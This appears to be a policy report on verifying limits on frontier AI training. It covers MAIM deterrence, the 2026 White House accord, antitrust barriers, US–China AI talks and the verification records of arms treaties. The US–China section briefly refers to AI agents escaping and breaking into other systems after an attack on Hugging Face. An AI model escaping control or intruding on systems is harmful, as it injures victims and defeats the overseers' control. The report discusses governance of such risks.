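In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states have less reason to seek dominance through AI if they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. They expect that a state close to dominance would frighten its rivals, because it could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of its system, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Large AI projects are vulnerable to this because they depend on big, conspicuous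 data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it describes how great powers would already behave, and they want to make it more stable. They propose that governments tell each other which projects would provoke a response and how far that response might go, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to show that a project is not a bid for dominance.

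Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation has to recognise an attack that has already happened, whereas a government trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to act against an unfinished model on the basis of a forecast. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI progress offers no comparably clear red line and that sabotage would only delay a determined state. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the draft treaty with Scher, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that drawing the line at the point where AI begins to improve itself with little human help may leave rivals too little time to react.

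A compute threshold would be a clearer line than "a bid for superintelligence", since both sides could calculate when a run would cross it. But as algorithms improve each year, runs below the threshold would produce more capable models. Estimates of a run's compute also have a wide margin of error, and few governments would attack another country over a dispute about how much compute it used.

Governments are likely to misjudge some projects even with good intelligence. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is a real violation, and that a government's analysts recognise 90% of real violations but also wrongly accuse 5% of innocent projects. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would identify 45 of the 50 violations and wrongly accuse about 48 of the 950 innocent projects, so just over half of their accusations would be false. That error rate would be tolerable for a request to visit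 a site. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), pointed out that governments could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in 2025 that sabotage under the scheme could lead to escalation. A country whose data centre had stopped working would have to decide whether to retaliate, perhaps without knowing who was responsible or whether more attacks were coming. The threat of sabotage deters nobody if carrying it out is so dangerous that rivals don't believe it, but if they do believe it, each crisis could end in a war between nuclear powers.

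Deterrence can also work against verification. A government that declares its sites for inspection also shows its rival where to attack. A country that fears sabotage will want to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground, which makes a breach harder for its rival to detect. Two governments that wanted both inspections and the threat of sabotage would have to convince each other that declared sites within the limit were safe from attack.

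The best defence of the theory put forward by Hendrycks and his co-authors is that these dangers exist whether or not anyone endorses it. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain permanent dominance will consider sabotage anyway, and it would be better if the two governments had discussed the limits beforehand. This is a good reason to hold talks about red lines, but a much weaker reason to rely on the threat of sabotage to limit training, because the threat works only in the last stage of a race and does not limit earlier training runs.

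### What companies have promised

American developers do have a common authority, the federal government, but it has chosen not to use its power over frontier training, and the companies have made promises instead. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked.

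On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to IANS, the accord has four layers. First, a company monitors its models during training and use, with controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work, and third, an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

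According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

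Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The auditors will thus start up to a month before they have minimum standards to apply.

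None of the accord's four layers limits training compute or requires a company to report it. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most AI chips, have not signed it, and neither has any Chinese developer. The accord also does little to help rivals check on each other, because the auditor reports to the company's own board. If OpenAI's auditor found a serious problem, Anthropic might never hear of it. In the earlier example's terms, the accord could improve each company's conduct without raising *p*.

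Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed going further on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate on how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate worldwide. A company can bring in evaluators on its own. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals. After the White House meeting, Amodei told reporters that the means to address AI's risks were "still under discussion", and that the companies needed to "win safely".

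Agreement among all the developers would be fragile. If eight companies could each build a frontier model and each had a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all eight would do so would be 66%. At 90% each, it would be 43%. One defector might not matter much if it were far behind, but a leading company would find it hard to hold off if it saw another company training a model.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a narrower scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, the developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause similar work while they all study the problem. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. In one version, a single auditor tests every participant's models, which would give the companies the shared information that the White House accord lacks. In another,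 the law requires the pause.

Employees are another source of information about what a company is doing. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. An engineer who moves from one company to another may know whether the first kept its promises. Confidentiality agreements can prevent that engineer from telling anyone, although they also have the legitimate purpose of protecting valuable model designs.

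Senior staff at the signatory companies have also voiced serious doubts. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about the risk of losing control of far more capable systems. According to the US broadcaster VOA, he called on researchers to leave the "default path".

### Competition law

A joint promise to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. Companies that agreed to train smaller models or release them later could look very much like a cartel.

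Good motives are not much of a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because, it argued, cheap engineering endangered the public. The court held that a trade group could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. The Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Unlike the carmakers' agreements, an agreement on AI would be meant to reduce a danger, but in both car cases the authorities objected to competitors jointly deciding how far a product should improve.

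Companies have some safer options. They can share safety research and write testing standards, as the White House accord envisages, provided they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or release dates. Each can slow down on its own without telling the others to follow. They can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, though a favourable reply doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Congress could grant an exemption, or the government could impose the limit itself, in which case the companies would only be obeying the law. Companies therefore need the government's help to get a binding limit on training compute, even if all of them are willing.

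### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No competition law applies between governments, and the United States and China have started to talk again. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

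Their next summit, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, produced the most definite commitments so far. China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two items under the name "super intelligence".

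Neither list explains how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it and what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July shows why these details matter. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would first have to work out whether it was an accident or an attack by the US government. A call within hours could help them if they believed it. For that, the two governments would need to agree on who calls, how soon, and what evidence the caller provides.

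Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described broader aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

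Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

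| Commitment | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Late 2024 | Affirmed by both presidents in Lima |
| Regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | September 2026 | Written summaries from both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Written summaries from both governments |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | 10 November 2026 | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation |
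| Cooperation on safety risks and human control | 19 November 2026 | Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks |
| Humans involved in all military decisions | 19 November 2026 | Bessent's interview with CNBC |

As of early December, none of these commitments limits training compute, and neither government has announced talks on such a limit. The commitments on nuclear and military decisions concern how people use a finished system, which a rival can hardly check by counting chips. A modest next step would be to use the incident channel for advance notice of very large runs, say above 10²⁶ FLOP. Notice alone would not limit training, but each side could compare the other's reports with its own satellite images and other intelligence, and find out how honest the reports were before agreeing to a limit.

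The talks also depend on the wider relationship between the United States and China. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman discussed an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years. Edelman said that such talks rest on mutual interest because the two governments don't trust each other. The American rule on rented chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, though Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

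The US government also seems to see little need for a limit. TechRadar reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their advantage and thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind".

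## How do arms treaties detect and answer violations?

In more than half a century of arms treaties, inspectors have confirmed that everything a country declared was in place while that country was making weapons material at undeclared sites. In other cases, someone found the hidden work but nobody acted on it. A treaty's record therefore depends on three separate results: whether the parties accounted for what they had declared, whether anyone found what they had not declared, and whether a finding led to a response.

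The bodies that check compliance are small, and some treaties have none. The figures below are rounded and describe recent years.

| Treaty | Who checks | Staff | Yearly budget | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Under 300 inspectors, plus several hundred analysts and technicians | About €160 million for safeguards | Nearly 3,000 in 2025 |
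| Argentine–Brazilian agreement | Joint agency of the two countries | About 20, plus some 100 part-time inspectors | A few million dollars | About 100 a year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About 500 | Over €80 million | Up to 241 industrial sites a year |
| New START (strategic arms) | The United States and Russia | No joint staff | No joint budget | Up to 18 a year by each side, none after March 2020 |
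| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Four officials, who support meetings | About $2 million | None |

### Nuclear material and the books that track it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between two groups of states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and can expect help in using it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

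Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 with a much weaker role than the authority the United States had proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan. Nuclear plants stay under national control, and the agency checks that nobody diverts material from them to weapons. Members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers open only selected facilities to the agency, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* explains, and no organization verifies their promise to disarm.

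The checks work like an audit. An operator measures all the material in a plant and lists it by type, quantity, form and place. The agency compares successive lists and calculates the material unaccounted for:

M = (B + A − R) − E

The amount of material a plant has at the beginning of a period, plus what arrives and minus what leaves, should equal the amount it has at the end. Because measurements are never exact, the two figures seldom match, even when no material has been diverted.

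The agency uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss matters. This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing (definition quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). The agency aims to detect such a loss within one month if the plutonium or highly enriched uranium has not been in a reactor, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter. The goal is three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because these take longer to turn into a weapon.

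This system works less well for large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors want to catch 95% of diversions and raise a false alarm in only 5% of years without diversion, the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 standard errors. That is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. If the plant balances its accounts every month and the error shrinks in proportion, the detectable loss falls to 22 kilograms, still enough for more than two weapons.

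Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplement measurement with seals and cameras. An intact seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it since the last count, and a camera shows whether anyone moved it. The agency's totals for 2025 were nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to a video shown at its November symposium and reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2023 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 38 inspectors at work each day, while the IAEA reports that its staff visited over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

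Some critics think the agency's significant quantities are far too high. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center describes an earlier proposal to cut those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, because a skilled designer needs much less for a weapon. One kilogram of plutonium would then count as a significant quantity, and the plant in the example would be even less likely to detect its loss by measurement.

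### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty and declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, and in November 1990 they again concluded, correctly, that all the declared fuel was in place. But in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites, Iraq was spending large sums on several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb.

Iraq's secret enrichment program was discovered only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 let inspectors go anywhere, and other governments gave them intelligence. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks rushing enrichment equipment out of a military base while guards fired into the air. Inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had planned to seize its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb from it between two inspections, but bombing interrupted the plan. The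 International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting had worked as designed, but the agency had looked almost only at declared material, and its visits, six months apart, were too infrequent to stop a quick diversion.

The agency's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, related research, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take swabs that can reveal microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency used this right 183 times in 2018, World Nuclear News reports.

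The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses information from sources other than declarations and inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Analysts sort the entries by country, then compare them with what the government has declared and what inspectors have seen. The agency evaluates each country about once a year.

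The protocol determines how much the agency can conclude, so "no diversion found" means quite different things in different countries. Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's latest annual results, says that the agency reached conclusions for 179 of 190 states for 2025. For 75 countries with a protocol, it found that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 63 with a protocol, it could say this only about declared material, because it was still looking for undeclared activity. For 32 countries without a protocol, its conclusion also covered only declared material.

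### From a finding to the Security Council

If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a breach, they report it to the director general, who informs the agency's 35-state board of governors. If the board finds the country in non-compliance, it must report this to the UN Security Council. The agency can do little more than end its technical help and suspend the country's membership rights. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

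| Country, year of report | What had come to light | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Secret enrichment of uranium | Condemned the breach, while inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania, 1992 | A tiny amount of plutonium from the Ceaușescu years, disclosed by the new government | No action needed |
| North Korea, 1993 | Signs of undeclared plutonium | Asked it to comply, without sanctions |
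| Libya, 2004 | An enrichment programme that Libya had agreed to give up | Welcomed the decision |
| Iran, 2006 | Many years of undeclared nuclear work | Imposed sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | A suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007 | No action |
| Iran, 2026 | Unexplained traces of uranium | No action reported by late November |

North Korea and Iran are better tests than Iraq or Libya of how well the UN Security Council can enforce arms treaties, because both resisted. The Council acted most firmly against Iraq, but Iraq had just lost a war, and Libya had already agreed to disarm.

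North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. Within a year of the first inspections, the agency's samples showed that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. The IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

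The response to North Korea came mostly from the United States, which in 1994 offered fuel oil and two power reactors if the country froze its plutonium production. Inspectors watched the freeze for eight years. It collapsed when the United States accused North Korea of running a separate enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the country tested its first bomb in 2006, and North Korea had carried out six tests by 2017. The IAEA cannot currently draw any safeguards conclusion about the country.

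Iran hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group named the site in 2002. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the agency's board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council demanded that Iran stop some of its work and imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted low limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to those limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding them in 2019.

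On 12 June 2025, after years of questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites, the board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors stopped work and left the country. According to the agency's latest report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, Iran's president signed a law in July suspending cooperation with the agency, the two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, and Iran declared that agreement over in November.

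A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, an interim accord between Washington and Tehran seemed to make inspections possible again. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the accord required access for inspectors, but *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had ruled out inspections two days earlier. That month the agency's board voted 21 to 3 to demand an account of the uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against both resolutions, and Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

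Before the first strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is between ten and eleven "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one weapon, which matches the ten weapons given in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Four Western governments quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* say it has been unable to track this stock for about 18 months.

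In its report of 13 November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency lacked the information to rule out diversion, but this does not show that Iran has moved any uranium to a weapons programme.

Iran's ambassador argues that the strikes made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and Iran, Russia and China want guarantees against further attacks before inspections fully resume. The four Western governments reply that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Iran has let inspectors into the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, so it can evidently arrange visits when it wants to, but its safety objection is hard to dismiss for a site that two air forces have bombed. The strikes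 damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended the accounting for material that inspectors had been measuring.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards in the 1970s and 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After military rule ended in both countries, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two governments renounced nuclear explosives and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in Rio de Janeiro.

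Under the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), created in 1991, Brazilian experts inspect Argentine plants and Argentine experts inspect Brazilian ones. Hiroshima for Peace lists these mutual inspections alongside those of the IAEA. Most of the inspectors work for nuclear organisations at home and join ABACC only for a mission, so its permanent staff can stay small. Two commissioners from each country supervise the agency. IAEA inspectors also visit the plants under a 1991 agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA. The two agencies share equipment and coordinate visits but draw their own conclusions.

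Argentina and Brazil have accounted for their declared nuclear material, and neither has publicly accused the other of hiding any. This record is weak evidence of how well ABACC, their joint inspection agency, would detect a determined cheat, because both governments had already lost interest in a bomb when they founded it. Their agreement also provides no strong response to violations. After a serious breach, the other country may end the agreement and inform the UN and the Organization of American States.

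Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because it considered the design a commercial secret. Brazil and the IAEA agreed that panels would hide the machines while inspectors checked the pipes and the uranium going in and out. Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine poses a harder problem because its fuel will be outside normal inspection while the submarine is at sea.

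### Chemical weapons: destroyed stocks and hidden ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it bans the weapons for all its members. Members had to declare their stocks and production plants and destroy them while inspectors watched.

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stocks were gone. No other treaty has verifiably eliminated a whole declared class of weapons on this scale.

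The chemical industry is harder to police, since ordinary plants use many of the same substances as weapons makers. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medicine and protection. Plants that handle larger amounts of the other scheduled chemicals must declare them, and many factories that make unlisted organic chemicals must also file declarations. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of a visit, and most others get 120 hours. With 241 visits a year and several thousand plants open to inspection, a typical plant can go well over a decade without a visit.

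On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members strong powers to investigate suspected cheating. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It may cover equipment and restrict inspectors' movement to protect secrets, and it can take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them inside the site.

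No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the team found nothing, the accused could claim to have been cleared. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that, and after almost thirty years without use it is probably a weaker deterrent than it once was.

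Syria, the hardest case, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint OPCW-UN mission shipped them out of the country during the civil war, and all were destroyed by January 2016, some aboard an American ship.

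Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. OPCW experts kept finding traces and documents that did not fit it, and investigators concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. The Security Council had set up a joint team to identify those responsible, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017, after the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. OPCW members then voted to create their own team, which attributed further attacks to the Syrian government, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

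The United States also launched missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. None of this made the government give up the chemical weapons it had kept. Inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in. The OPCW estimated that inspectors might need to visit more than 100 locations, several times the number Assad's government had declared.

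Inspectors can verify that a state has destroyed its declared weapons and still miss weapons it never declared, as the Russian case suggests. The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain expelled Russian diplomats and organised sanctions with its allies, but did not demand a challenge inspection.

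### Strategic arms: satellites, then visits, then neither limits nor visits

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic arms, meaning long-range nuclear missiles and later bombers, in 1972. With no inspectors, each side monitored the other through its national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide weapons. The negotiators limited things a satellite could count, such as missile silos and submarines, rather than the number of warheads inside a missile.

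A related treaty of 1972 limited missile defences and allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, but in 1989 it admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down. The satellites detected the violation early, but the response consisted of six years of complaints, which succeeded only when the Soviet leadership wanted better relations.

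The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles introduced inspectors. Under it, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed a permanent team outside a missile factory in the other. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, followed in 1991 and allowed many kinds of inspection. The intermediate-range treaty later failed over a dispute that nobody could settle. The United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

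New START, signed in 2010, combined these methods. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists of their weapons, with an identification number for each weapon. They also notified each other of changes between lists. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports more than 25,000 of these notifications over 15 years, or four to five a day.

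Each side could make 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened its nose so that they could count the covered warheads. If 10% of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. Inspectors could easily miss a small excess, but it would have made little military difference.

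While inspections continued, New START kept both arsenals close to what the parties had declared. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023, the United States formally accused Russia of violating its duty to admit inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month because of American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. No third party could rule on the dispute, so the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

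The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* reports that the Russian foreign ministry had said the day before that neither side was bound by any of its obligations. President Trump had not accepted Putin's offer to observe the limits for another year. His arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that China refuses to join and that Russia wants any wider deal to cover Britain and France.

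DiNanno had a point about the treaty's scope, since China may have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. But the United States and Russia still have roughly 4,000 each, and dropping the limits between them does not restrain China.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither government published such a deal, and it would have expired in August. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said on 28 September that talks on a successor to New START should have begun "yesterday". Both countries can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, but they can no longer see inside the missiles, and no treaty limit now binds either country.

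### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members, now nearly 190, to develop, make or keep biological weapons. Members did not have to declare their stocks or let anyone watch them being destroyed, so there are no binding declarations to check their stocks against. Since 1987 they have been expected to send in yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many never do, and nobody checks the reports.

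A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a breach can call a consultative meeting or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. No member complained to the Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for an inquiry; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten Council members abstained.

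The worst violator of the Biological Weapons Convention was the Soviet Union, one of the three states that keep the treaty's official documents. Soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height, the whole Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

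In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Several respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Outsiders had no right to visit the plant, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council.

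Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and their experts toured some sites in 1991. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with the two countries, but these ended within a few years, and outsiders have never entered its main military biological laboratories. The huge violation lasted about two decades, and the response gave nobody a way to confirm that it had ended.

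From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add checks to the treaty. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits, and admit investigators after a suspicious outbreak or accusation. A new organisation in The Hague would have run the system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the roughly 200-page draft, and the talks collapsed.

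American officials objected that the visits would not catch a cheat and would expose trade secrets and biodefence research. The first objection had some force. A fermenter that makes vaccine one week can grow anthrax the next, a weapon needs only a small starting culture, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence within hours. Supporters of the protocol answered that regular visits would make a programme as large as Biopreparat much harder to disguise, even if they missed a small one. Members set up a working group on compliance and verification in 2022, but the convention still has no inspectors.

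## What makes states join and comply with other international regimes?

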